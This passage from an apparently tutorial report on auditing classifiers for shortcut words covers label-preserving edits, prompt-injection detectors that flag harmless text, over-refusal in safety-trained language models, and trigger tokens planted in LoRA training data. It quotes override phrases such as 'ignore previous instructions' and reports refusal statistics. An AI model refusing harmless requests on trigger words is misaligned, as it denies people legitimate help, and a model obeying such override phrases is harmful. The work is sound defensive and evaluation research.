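An auditor can reduce the risk by choosing a second dataset with different sources, authors and labelling instructions. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, recommends testing on at least one other dataset and checking whether text length drives the results. Testing on another dataset can expose problems that no list of words would reveal. In the fake-news collection that *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* examines, all the real articles came from one news agency,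 whose name appeared in 99.2% of them. Removing the name, the topic labels and duplicate articles lowered F1 by only 1.2 points, because the classifier could still recognise the agency's articles by their general style.

Three classifiers trained on these articles did little better than chance on LIAR, an independently built collection of political claims, with areas under the curve of 0.54 to 0.57. Some of this failure may come from the difference between full articles and short claims, but the result still shows that the original score was a poor measure of whether the classifiers could recognise false claims.

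### Asking people to judge the words

People still have to judge the candidates that all these checks produce, and the wording of the question affects their answers. Wang and colleagues showed three annotators several sentences containing each word and asked, "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". Chew and colleagues asked three annotators whether the word was "causally related to the labels", giving "amazing" as an example of a related word and "computer" as an unrelated one.

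Chew and colleagues' annotators judged "not" and "problem", among other words, to be spurious for film reviews. They may have meant that "not" isn't sufficient for a label, although it can be necessary. An auditor should ask about sufficiency and necessity separately. Annotators confirmed 53% of Chew and colleagues' top 50 words for SST-2 and 32% of Wang and colleagues', but the methods are hard to compare because the two groups of annotators answered differently worded questions.

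Annotators can also agree by chance. Wang and Culotta's two annotators agreed on 96% of words, but two people who label about half the words spurious at random would agree on about 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If both annotators labelled about 45% of words spurious, as in the final data, their kappa would be about 0.92. Ramponi and Tonelli's two annotators judged 200 tokens from hate-speech data and had a kappa of 0.69, which rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements. Many of the hard cases were fragments of words, which is another reason to give annotators whole words.

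A few sample sentences are usually enough to judge a word. Wang and colleagues tested this on a batch of 25 words and found that judgements based on five sentences agreed 84% of the time with judgements based on every sentence containing the word. An auditor could use five sentences per word to sort a long list, then check more before removing a word from the training data. The sample should include texts with each label, because a reader who sees "Spielberg" only in favourable reviews may find it harder to imagine the name in an unfavourable one.

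## Checking suspect words by rewriting the text without changing its label

Deleting "excellent" from a review removes some of the evidence for its label, so even a good classifier should become less confident, and that drop doesn't show that the word is a shortcut. A label-preserving edit avoids this problem by removing the suspect word or pattern and rewriting the text so that the correct label stays the same. If the prediction still changes, the model was relying on the word itself and not only on what the text means.

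For example, "Spielberg directs a dull, slow film" could become "The director's new film is dull and slow". Both sentences are unfavourable, but the toy classifier's probability of "favourable" falls from 0.731 to 0.119.

An auditor can write such edits by hand for one word. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK procedure automates the whole process, from proposing patterns to testing whether a model uses them.

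### Proposing patterns and filtering them

Ravuru and Srivastava showed GPT-4o 5,000 training examples from MNLI, in batches of 40 and without their labels. They asked it for superficial patterns that recur across the examples but aren't needed for the task. GPT-4o described each pattern in words and as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. For the pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01, the code checks whether the first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no".

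Because the pattern is written as code, a program can find every text that contains it and later confirm that an edit has removed it. Some of the code was wrong, so another model, Qwen3-32B, compared it with the description and with its results on the examples, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty lines. Of 625 proposed patterns, 172 remained after these checks and the removal of near-duplicates.

UNMASK next runs 516 tests, checking each of the 172 patterns for a correlation with each of the three labels. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false positives among the positive results to 5%. A pattern also needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and must pass again on the 30% of examples set aside for this check. Ravuru and Srivastava then ranked the patterns by a mix of odds ratio, frequency and precision, and kept the top ten.

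This search can find patterns that a ranking of single words would miss. On CivilComments, the ten words most associated with a label were all insults, while UNMASK's ten patterns covered six of the eight identities marked in the data. The search doesn't depend on GPT-4o, since the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b proposed nine of the same ten patterns when Ravuru and Srivastava repeated it on MNLI for about three dollars.

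### Screening and editing

Before editing any text, UNMASK screens each pattern using its counter-evidence group. For negation, this group contains the pairs whose second sentence has a negation word but doesn't contradict the first. The negation pattern passes if the model predicts "contradiction" significantly more often in this group than in pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the edits later confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so passing the screen is weak evidence that a model relies on a pattern.

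The editing stage has four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a sentence pair, its correct label and the patterns to remove. It has to change as little as possible, keep the label, and avoid simply swapping in near-synonyms.
2. The code for each pattern checks whether it is gone.
3. Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the original label.
4. If a check fails, GPT-4o receives feedback and a record of its earlier attempts, then tries again, up to a fixed limit.

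In one MNLI pair about temples in Nepal, the first sentence says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, and the second says that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". The second sentence was edited to say that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The pair is still a contradiction, and the code counts the negation as removed.

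But the edit passes the code's check only because the list of negation words includes "can't" and not "cannot". The edited sentence still contains a negation, so a model that treats any negation as a sign of contradiction could still respond to it. Edits like this one could therefore make the model's reliance on negation look smaller than it is. An auditor should read a sample of the edits, even when they all pass the check.

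### The paired test

For each edited text, UNMASK calculates the shift

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where the label is the one that the pattern correlates with. A negative shift means that removing the pattern made the model less inclined to predict that label. Because each text is compared with its own edited version, differences in difficulty between texts cancel out. A pattern counts as exploited if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

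| Pattern in MNLI | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Shift for BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both models |
| More than half the words shared | Follows | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both models |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Follows | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both models |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both models |
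| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradicts | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both models |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both models |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There" or "is", then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | Contradicts | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
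| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The strength of a correlation was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on it. The three patterns based on shared words had fairly low odds ratios but produced the largest shifts. The nine confirmed patterns represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts, since three measure shared words in different ways and five involve negation or absolute terms.

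Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses the pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01, but the evidence is weak, and BERT may still rely on it. BERT's average shift was larger for this pattern than for two of the confirmed ones, but the test had only 27 pairs because the pattern occurs in 1% of contradictions. They estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. An 80% chance at their significance level would require about 120 pairs.

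The results for RoBERTa are more convincing. RoBERTa was given the same edits as BERT, and its average shift was less than 3 points in all three training runs for the three patterns confirmed only for BERT.

### How often the edits keep the label

The test depends on the edits preserving the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved it, 45 of 50 for MNLI and 49 of 50 for CivilComments. The five MNLI failures were borderline cases where the edit softened the claim, such as by changing "never" to "rarely".

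Even a small error rate matters when the shifts are small. If 10% of edits changed the label, and a model without shortcuts responded by lowering its probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0, the average shift would be about −10 points. That is larger than the shift for four of BERT's nine confirmed patterns. Edits that soften a claim should have a smaller effect, and for two of the four patterns the same edits barely changed RoBERTa's probabilities, so changed labels are an unlikely explanation there. They could explain the other two, negation in the second sentence and "never" in only one sentence, because both models' probabilities shifted. Repeating the test without the doubtful edits would show whether changed labels caused the shifts.

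The choice of model to check the labels also affects the error rate. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such models with 90 human participants. Its edits were meant to change the label, but the models still had to label edited texts, as they do here. The most reliable models had not been fine-tuned on the dataset and came from a different family than the model that wrote the edits. Fine-tuned models were generally the most accurate on the original texts but often disagreed with people about the edited ones. Even the best choices differed from the human results by 22.78 percentage points on average. UNMASK uses models from different families, GPT-4o to edit and Qwen3-32B to check, but people still need to read some of the edits.

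### Why strongly correlated sentiment words passed the test

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to BERT classifiers trained on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and the longer reviews of IMDB. It found ten patterns in each, with average odds ratios of about 5, similar to those in MNLI. All were groups of sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred in enough texts to test. None counted as exploited, and the average shifts were −0.26 points for SST-2 and −0.67 points for IMDB.

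The classifiers may still rely on "excellent", although an appendix to the paper describes these patterns as correlations the models have learned to ignore. An edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review favourable must express the praise in other words. A classifier that recognises those words will make the same prediction, however much it relied on "excellent" before.

Suppose the toy classifier also has weights of +1.3 for "gladly" and +1.0 for "again". The table shows the probability it assigns to "favourable" when the auditor deletes a word and when the auditor rewrites the sentence without that word.

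| Original text | Original | Word deleted | Rewritten, same correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An excellent film | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.909 ("A film I'd gladly see again") |
| Spielberg directs a dull, slow film | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.119 ("The director's new film is dull and slow") |

Deleting either word causes a large drop, but rewriting the text causes one only for "Spielberg". Deleting a sentiment word can also sharply change a real classifier's prediction. For the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", Harbecke and Alt found that the largest drop from deleting one word was 1, the highest possible value. A rewrite that called the film hackneyed and patronising would probably have left the prediction unchanged.

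Deletion therefore measures whether the prediction depends on anything the word contributes, including its meaning, while a label-preserving edit measures whether it depends on that particular wording. The edit is thus better at separating shortcuts from evidence, and Ravuru and Srivastava use this distinction to interpret the sentiment results in their main text. They expected no exploited patterns, because sentiment words express what the classifier is supposed to detect.

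The film-review classifiers may still have shortcuts despite this result. The ten SST-2 patterns included no names, although earlier tests on the same data had flagged "spielberg". A name may be too rare in 5,000 examples to pass the statistical filters. The experiment also used only one training run of one type of model. In a long review, dozens of other words may support the prediction after an edit removes a few.

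A large shift shows that the model relies too much on particular wording, but that wording may still be a legitimate sign of the label. The largest shift on CivilComments, −66.8 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". These words are evidence of toxicity, but BERT seems to have had trouble recognising toxic comments that expressed hostility in other ways.

### When an edit changes more than the pattern

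Language models asked to change one feature of a text tend to change others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RATE*, using reward models, which score the quality of a text and help to train language models. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite a film review full of typing errors, changing only whether the first letter was a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and the review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone comparing the two versions would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the first letter.

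Their solution is to rewrite twice. The second rewrite restores the original property, and the comparison is between the two rewritten versions, neither of which has typing errors. In this example both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the first letter is zero. For a suspect word, the calculation becomes

effect = f(word removed, then restored) − f(word removed)

Another test used a sentiment classifier and sets of reviews in which the longer ones were increasingly likely to be favourable. Comparing the average scores of long and short reviews suggested that length had a growing effect. Rewriting the reviews once gave an estimate of this effect that was near zero but drifted as the correlation increased, while the estimate from rewriting them twice stayed near zero.

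The method assumes that the unwanted changes are similar in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the word's effect. The second assumption is more plausible for log-odds than for probabilities, because probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. Cost is rarely an obstacle, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about 60 dollars.

More careful rewriting instructions may also help. *LIBERTy* (2026) compares several prompts, including one that names only the property to change and one that tells the model to keep every other property fixed. An auditor removing a director's name could ask the model to preserve the review's length, tone and opinions.

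Another problem with UNMASK is that it removes all the patterns it finds in a text at once. The edit to the sentences about Nepal removed four patterns, so the resulting shift in the prediction counts towards all four. Ravuru and Srivastava treat the shift as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes, but that holds only if the patterns push the prediction in the same direction, because otherwise their effects partly cancel. On CivilComments, edits that removed interjections along with other patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points. When the edits removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.068). To test one word, an auditor should therefore remove only that word.

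UNMASK can also only test patterns that a line of code can detect. Code can count words or shared vocabulary, but it can't reliably recognise sarcasm, a formal style or a change of topic. An auditor could describe such a pattern in words and have a language model judge whether the edit removed it, but the model's judgement would be another possible source of error.

### A protocol for one suspect word

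Deletion, replacement, insertion and rewriting have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use all four:

1. Delete the word from texts that contain it, and separately delete a control word from the same texts.
2. Replace the word with something neutral, such as "the director" for "Spielberg" or "recent" for "excellent".
3. Insert the word into correctly classified texts with the opposite label, and separately insert a control word. Leave out any text whose correct label changes.
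4. Rewrite the texts from step 1 so that the word is gone and the correct label is the same. Have a second model and a person check the labels, then restore the word with a second rewrite and compare the two versions.

An effect is large if it exceeds a threshold that the auditor set beforehand using control words or control edits. The auditor should first compare the effects of deletion and replacement. If both are large or both are small, they show whether removing the word affects the prediction. If only deletion has a large effect, the likely cause is that it broke the sentence. If only replacement does, the new phrase is probably changing the prediction, and the auditor should try another. Once the two steps agree, the auditor can interpret the other results as follows.

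| Removing the word | Inserting it | Rewriting without it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | A shortcut, if the word isn't evidence. If it is, the model treats it as enough and misses the same meaning in other words |
| Large | Large | Small | Evidence to which the model gives too much weight, like "excellent" in a complaint that praises the costumes |
| Large | Small | Large | Part of a phrase that the model relies on, or evidence it recognises only in this wording |
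| Large | Small | Small | Evidence that the model uses properly |
| Small | Large | Large | A shortcut with substitutes elsewhere in the text, which the rewrite also removed |
| Small | Large | Small | A shortcut whose substitutes survived the rewrite, or a word that matters only when other evidence is weak |
| Small | Small | Large | A rewrite that changed something besides the word |
| Small | Small | Small | No sign that the model relies on the word, if there were enough texts |

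Merging these results into one importance score would lose information. Balkır and colleagues compared two abuse classifiers using SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The word "Muslims" had nearly the same average importance in both, 0.39 and 0.37, but one classifier wrongly flagged 78% of harmless mentions of Muslims and the other flagged 22%.

The number of texts needed depends on how much the shifts vary. In UNMASK's MNLI tests, the shifts had a standard deviation of roughly 30 points, judging by the t-statistics. With that much variation, about 110 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 10 points at the 1% significance level. Detecting an average shift of 3 points takes about 1,200 pairs.

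In the earlier invented set of 200 reviews that mention Spielberg and that a neural classifier calls favourable, deleting his name flipped 46 predictions, compared with 4 for the control word. Suppose that replacing his name with "the director" flips 43, so broken grammar isn't the cause. The auditor then inserts his name into 300 unfavourable reviews, which flips 54 predictions, while inserting a character's name flips 9.

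For the last step, suppose the code and the second model accept 170 rewritten reviews, and a person rejects 10 because the opinion has changed. In the remaining 160, the probability of "favourable" is on average 14 points lower without the name than after the second rewrite restores it. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 19 points. All the effects are large, as in the first row of the table, and a director's name doesn't indicate whether the reviewer liked the film, so the auditor can conclude that this classifier uses "Spielberg" as a shortcut.

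## What happens when a classifier that relies on such words is deployed

An audit can show that a classifier relies on a shortcut, but the harm depends on which texts the classifier receives and what happens to those it mislabels. If a film-review classifier relies on "Spielberg", a few reviews are mislabeled. The same kind of fault can make a security filter block a customer's question, or a moderation system remove one group's comments more often than another's.

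### False alarms on harmless text

In a prompt injection, an attacker gives a language model text, such as "ignore previous instructions", that is meant to override the developer's instructions. Many companies run a classifier on incoming text to catch these attacks before they reach the model. But harmless requests can contain the same words. ProtectAIv2, an open-source detector, flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code.

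Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure this problem:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless requests, then picked the words that ranked much higher among the attacks.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed words that it didn't consider typical of attacks, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. This left 113 trigger words.
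3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.
4. GPT-4o-mini and then human reviewers checked that the sentences were harmless.

NotInject is a counter-evidence group, so every alarm on it is false. Four open-source detectors each flagged at least 40% of its sentences. LakeraGuard and Llama Guard 3 raised far fewer false alarms but missed too many real attacks to be reliable.

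Li and Liu also searched for trigger words in their own detector by running every token in its vocabulary through it, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so the detector should not flag any of them. This is a quick way to test whether a token alone is sufficient to trigger the detector, and it needs no labelled texts, although a token may have a different effect in a sentence.

A high false alarm rate on NotInject doesn't prove that the trigger words cause the alarms, because the sentences may be unusual in other ways. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the words are the cause by removing them from the 113 sentences that contain three. The table gives the percentage of harmless texts that each detector flagged.

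| Detector | Ordinary harmless texts | Sentences with three trigger words | Same sentences without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Trigger words account for most of the false alarms from ProtectAIv2 and PromptGuard 2, but hardly any from Deepset, which flags two thirds of ordinary harmless texts anyway. Li and colleagues report that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. Their largest gap, 49.4 points for LakeraGuard, is between two different sets of texts, one of which has three trigger words in each sentence. Removing those words lowered LakeraGuard's false-alarm rate by only about 11 points, which is a better estimate of their effect.

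More trigger words tend to cause more false alarms. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on NotInject. These models screen for unsafe content in general, not only prompt injection. The results for five of them follow, with the number of false alarms out of 113 in brackets.

| Model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% (2) | 5.31% (6) | 10.62% (12) |
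| Qwen3Guard | 0% (0) | 0.88% (1) | 3.54% (4) |
| WildGuard | 0.88% (1) | 0.88% (1) | 2.65% (3) |
| ShieldGemma | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

Granite's increase from 2 to 12 false alarms is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01 by Fisher's exact test). The increases for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard involve too few sentences to rule out chance. An auditor who tested only sentences with one trigger word would have missed most of Granite's false alarms.

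Lek and colleagues developed LLaDA-Guard, which is a generative classifier. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can restore them, once assuming that the text is safe and once assuming that it is unsafe. It flags the text if

log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

is above zero. Lek and colleagues argue, as Li, Kumar and Pathak did, that a model that has to account for the whole text is less likely to react to a few words.

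The NotInject results fit this argument but don't establish it. ShieldGemma, which predicts the label directly, also had no false alarms. Avoiding false alarms is easier for a model that flags little, and ShieldGemma's average F1 on other safety tests was between 35 and 75, depending on its size, compared with 85 for LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard also wrongly flagged 12% of a different set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", compared with 23% for WildGuard and 5% for Llama Guard 3.

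A language model wrote the NotInject sentences around chosen words, so they may not resemble what people ask. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) took 872 harmless prompts from public collections, choosing ones about security, instructions or system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model). They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, to detect prompt injection. The fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.988 on its ordinary test set and flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts there, but it flagged 31.4% of the 872 prompts.

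They could trace the cause more directly in a simpler classifier based on weighted word counts, which flagged 46.2% of the same prompts. Words with large weights towards "attack" included "disregard", "instructions", "internal" and "hidden". One person asked for an explanation of why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, and the classifier gave the request a 0.717 probability of being an attack. Another asked for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking, and that request got 0.850. The classifier would have blocked both requests, although both people wanted to make a system safer.

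Some of the problem comes from phrasing rather than individual words. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of prompts with an instruction-like construction such as "act as a…", compared with 24.7% of the others. Deleting one word at a time may therefore miss part of the cause.

Raising the threshold for an alarm didn't solve the problem. DeBERTa assigned an attack probability of at least 0.9 to about a third of the 872 prompts and another 600 that Shire and Kim wrote, taken together. No threshold reduced false alarms on the 872 prompts to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more, and the lowest rate possible with that F1 was 22.6% on average. Adding 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on Shire and Kim's 600 prompts, which resembled those examples, but left the rate on the 872 public prompts at 31.0%.

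These prompts come from the topics most likely to trigger false alarms, so 31.4% is not an estimate of the false alarm rate in ordinary use. But even a low rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that if one message in 1,000 is an attack, only 7% of DeBERTa's alarms would be real, which is about 13 false alarms for every attack it catches. Their calculation uses DeBERTa's false alarm rate on ordinary text, so the share of real alarms would be lower for a service whose customers often discuss security.

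### Refusals set off by wording

Safety training can teach a language model to associate certain words with refusal, so the model can refuse a harmless request even without a separate detector. A security student who asks how to protect a website from an exploit might get the same refusal as someone who wants to attack the website.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, look for these words with a variant of the deletion drop. They start from a harmful request that the model refuses, replace one token of the request with a neutral mask, and measure how much the probability of the refusal changes:

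sensitivity of token i = | average of [log p(t | request with i masked) − log p(t | full request)] |

The average runs over the tokens t of the original refusal. The model doesn't write a new answer, so testing a request of L tokens takes L + 1 runs. Liu and colleagues repeat this for three ways of formatting the request and average the results. They also keep the model's written reasoning fixed, which isolates the effect on the final answer. But if that reasoning already ends in a decision to refuse, masking a word in the request may have little effect, and the score will understate how much the word mattered.

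An auditor should keep the sign of the change, which the vertical bars remove, because it shows whether a word encourages or discourages refusal. Suppose the average log-probability of the refusal is −1.0. If masking "exploit" lowers it to −1.8 and masking "defend" raises it to −0.2, both words score 0.8, although only "exploit" was supporting the refusal.

A word that scores high in a harmful request isn't necessarily a shortcut either, because it may be good evidence of what the person wants. Liu and colleagues address this by having GPT-4o write harmless requests that contain the highest-scoring words, then training the model to answer them helpfully. The table shows results for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, with false refusals averaged over three sets of harmless requests.

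| Version of the model | False refusals | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 1.67% | 46.42% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 74.33% | 99.91% |
| DeShortcut-Align | 31.00% | 97.07% |

False refusals fell by more than half, but the share of harmful requests that the model handled unsafely rose from 0.09% to 2.93%. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how dangerous those harmful requests are and how many harmful and harmless requests the model receives. A 31% false refusal rate on harmless but sensitive requests is still high.

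Choosing words by their scores explains only part of the improvement. In a comparison using supervised fine-tuning, false refusals fell from 48.67% to 28.00% when the harmless requests used the highest-scoring words, and to 35.33% when they used randomly chosen words. Random words therefore achieved about two thirds of the reduction. But the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely also fell, from 90.2% to 85.9% with the high-scoring words and to 80.2% with the random ones.

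Some refusals have no trigger word. Li, Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3 two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. After fine-tuning with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, the model refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Before fine-tuning, it had refused them 0.5% and 4% of the time. Attacks often come late in the training prompts, so the model seems to have learned to treat a late position as a sign of an attack. Swapping the two questions would reveal this, but deleting words from the second question probably wouldn't.

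### Unequal errors between groups

The errors a shortcut word causes occur in the texts that contain it. If the word is the name of a religion or an ethnic group, the classifier treats some people's comments much worse than others'.

The unrepaired BERT classifier that Ravuru and Srivastava trained on CivilComments had an average accuracy of 92.59%, or about 74 errors per 1,000 comments. In the worst group, its accuracy was 58.97%, or about 410 errors per 1,000. A moderation team that saw only the average would have no reason to expect that the classifier does little better than chance on one group.

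Worst-group accuracy doesn't show which kind of error people face, because the worst of the 16 groups could contain either toxic or harmless comments. Low accuracy on harmless comments means the site wrongly removes what people say about themselves or their community, while low accuracy on toxic comments means abuse against that community stays up. An auditor should therefore report false alarms and missed cases separately for each identity.

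When groups are small, the lowest of the 16 measured accuracies also tends to fall below that group's true accuracy. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80% in every group and the test set had 100 comments from each, each measured accuracy would typically be off by about four points, and the lowest of the 16 would average about 73%. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap as large as BERT's unless the worst group is very small, but it can easily change the order of groups with similar accuracies.

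The 2026 audits described earlier, by Wang and Song and by Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, changed only the identity word. This gives stronger evidence of unequal treatment than comparing accuracy between groups, because some groups' comments may be harder to classify than others'.

### Failure when the data change

A shortcut works only while the word stays correlated with the label in the same way as in the training data. Misinformation detectors are especially vulnerable to changes in this correlation because the news changes constantly. A detector trained when most false stories were angry in tone may learn to classify stories by their anger rather than their claims.

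Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured what happens when such a relationship reverses for four cues: sentiment, writing style, topic and perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to a language model). For each cue, they chose training texts where the cue was linked to the label and test texts where the link was reversed. As a control, they trained the same detector on a random sample of the same size. The table gives the accuracy of a DeBERTa detector on three of their 16 datasets, first with the random training sample and then with the reversed cue.

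| Cue | Pheme | AntiVax | Kaggle2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.7% → 31.0% | 96.1% → 90.2% | 100% → 100% |
| Style | 85.4% → 70.7% | 100% → 100% | 88.9% → 88.9% |
| Topic | 79.7% → 64.1% | 100% → 100% | 98.7% → 98.7% |
| Perplexity | 82.5% → 42.1% | 92.7% → 87.3% | 100% → 98.6% |

On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, the detector's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0% when sentiment suggested the wrong label. On Kaggle2, its accuracy barely fell. Judging by the percentages, some of the test sets seem to contain only a few dozen texts, so small differences between datasets mean little, but chance can't explain a drop as large as the one on Pheme.

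The good results on Kaggle2 don't show that the detector uses the meaning of the stories. It may not have relied on sentiment because the dataset offers an easier shortcut, as in the fake-news collection where all the real articles came from one agency. The test also reverses the cue completely, which rarely happens in practice, so the drops in accuracy show how vulnerable a detector is but don't predict how much accuracy it will lose once deployed.

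Detectors that prompt a language model without training it on the data were less affected. Wan and colleagues also had a language model rewrite texts in a formal or informal tone, linked the tone to the label in training, and reversed the link in the test. Average accuracy across the 16 datasets fell from 78.1% to 8.8% for BERT, but only from 58.8% to 56.4% for a prompted Llama 3 model. The prompted model could not learn the link because it was not trained on the data, but it was a poor detector to begin with, so BERT would still be the better choice for ordinary data.

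A change of subject can cause errors even without any reversal. Shire and Kim tested their injection detectors on medical, legal, financial and programming texts. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, flagged 0.2% of harmless medical texts but 25.4% of harmless legal ones. The legal figure varied widely between training runs, though the word-count classifier had nearly the same rate, 25.2%. DistilBERT also caught at least 99% of attacks in three of the four fields but only 43.5% in the fourth. A single score for all four fields would have hidden both the false alarms and the missed attacks, so an auditor should test each field where the classifier will be used.

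### Words planted in the training data

The shortcuts so far arose by accident, but someone who can alter the training data can also create one on purpose. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They added a single date to every training text of one class, then added a date to all 25,000 test texts.

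| Training data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted date | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date planted in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date planted in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

One token was enough to decide almost every prediction, regardless of the rest of the text. Using a large model didn't prevent the problem either. In a test with more planted dates in half the texts of one class, a model with 24 billion parameters was about 12 points more accurate on test texts containing the dates than on clean ones.

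Ordinary testing can miss a word planted in the training data, because the word may never occur in the test set. Deleting words from the test texts can miss it too, since an auditor can only delete words that appear in them. If other people supplied the training data, the auditor should also run the deletion test on a sample of the training texts.

Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest two other ways to detect planted words. The first uses only the labelled data and calculates how uncertain the label remains once a token is known:

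H(label | token) = −Σ p(label | token) · log₂ p(label | token)

With two classes, H is 1 if the token occurs equally often with each label and 0 if it always occurs with the same one. H is 0.47 for a word that occurs in 90 favourable and 10 unfavourable reviews. Most tokens in clean data have a high H, so a planted token should stand out. Tokens that occurred in fewer than 50 texts were left out, which reduces false leads from rare words but would also hide a token planted in only a few texts. The measure doesn't distinguish a planted word from good evidence such as "excellent", so someone still has to read the list.

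The second method uses entropy to measure how spread out the model's attention is. Entropy falls when the model concentrates on a planted token. In one example, the entropy was 6.90 for a text with planted dates and 7.60 for a text without them. Mateos Salles and colleagues recommend investigating a dataset if the entropy for one class is consistently below 95% of the entropy for the other.

This threshold could also produce false alarms, because attention entropy depends on the length of the text. If a model spreads its attention evenly, halving the length lowers the entropy by 1 bit. Starting from 7.60 bits, that is a 13% fall, well past the threshold even though nothing was planted. An auditor should compare texts of similar length, then test any suspicious token by deleting it and measuring the drop.

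### When a shortcut does little harm

Relying on a shortcut isn't always worth fixing. The extra errors it causes on the counter-evidence group are roughly

number of such texts × (error rate with the word − error rate without it)

In the earlier example, the classifier mislabelled 40% of unfavourable reviews that mentioned Spielberg and 10% of those that didn't. If a website receives 20 unfavourable reviews mentioning him each month, the shortcut causes about six extra errors. It may also prevent a few errors on favourable reviews. If the site uses the labels only to estimate what share of its reviews are favourable, six errors among 10,000 reviews hardly matter.

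This estimate holds only while the data stay the same. If Spielberg's next film fails and 200 unfavourable reviews arrive in a month, the same shortcut causes about 60 errors, most of them in reviews of the film that readers are currently looking up. An operator can watch for this by having people label a random sample of texts containing the word each month and comparing the share of each label with that in the training data. Stable overall accuracy doesn't rule out the problem, because the affected texts may be too few to change it.

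The harm from each error matters as much as the number of errors. Six wrong labels in a monthly summary are harmless, but if a classifier wrongly blocks six requests, one could be from someone asking for urgent help. The errors may also all affect the same people. A shortcut that affects only 0.1% of all comments could still affect most of the comments one community posts.

Human review reduces the harm if people see the errors in time to correct them. A moderator who checks each flagged comment before removing it can catch false alarms, but nobody can do this when a detector blocks messages automatically. When 13 of every 14 alarms are false, reviewers may also start dismissing real ones. Reviewing only flagged texts doesn't catch the cases that the classifier missed. To find those, reviewers need to read a random sample of the texts it let through, including some that contain the suspect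 word.

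## Repairing the classifier and testing it again

After an audit confirms a shortcut, the developer can repair the classifier, restrict its use or withdraw it. The right repair depends on whether the task needs the shortcut word. A sentiment classifier doesn't need "Spielberg", but if it ignored "not", it would classify "not good" as positive.

| Repair | What it changes | Words it suits |
|---|---|---|
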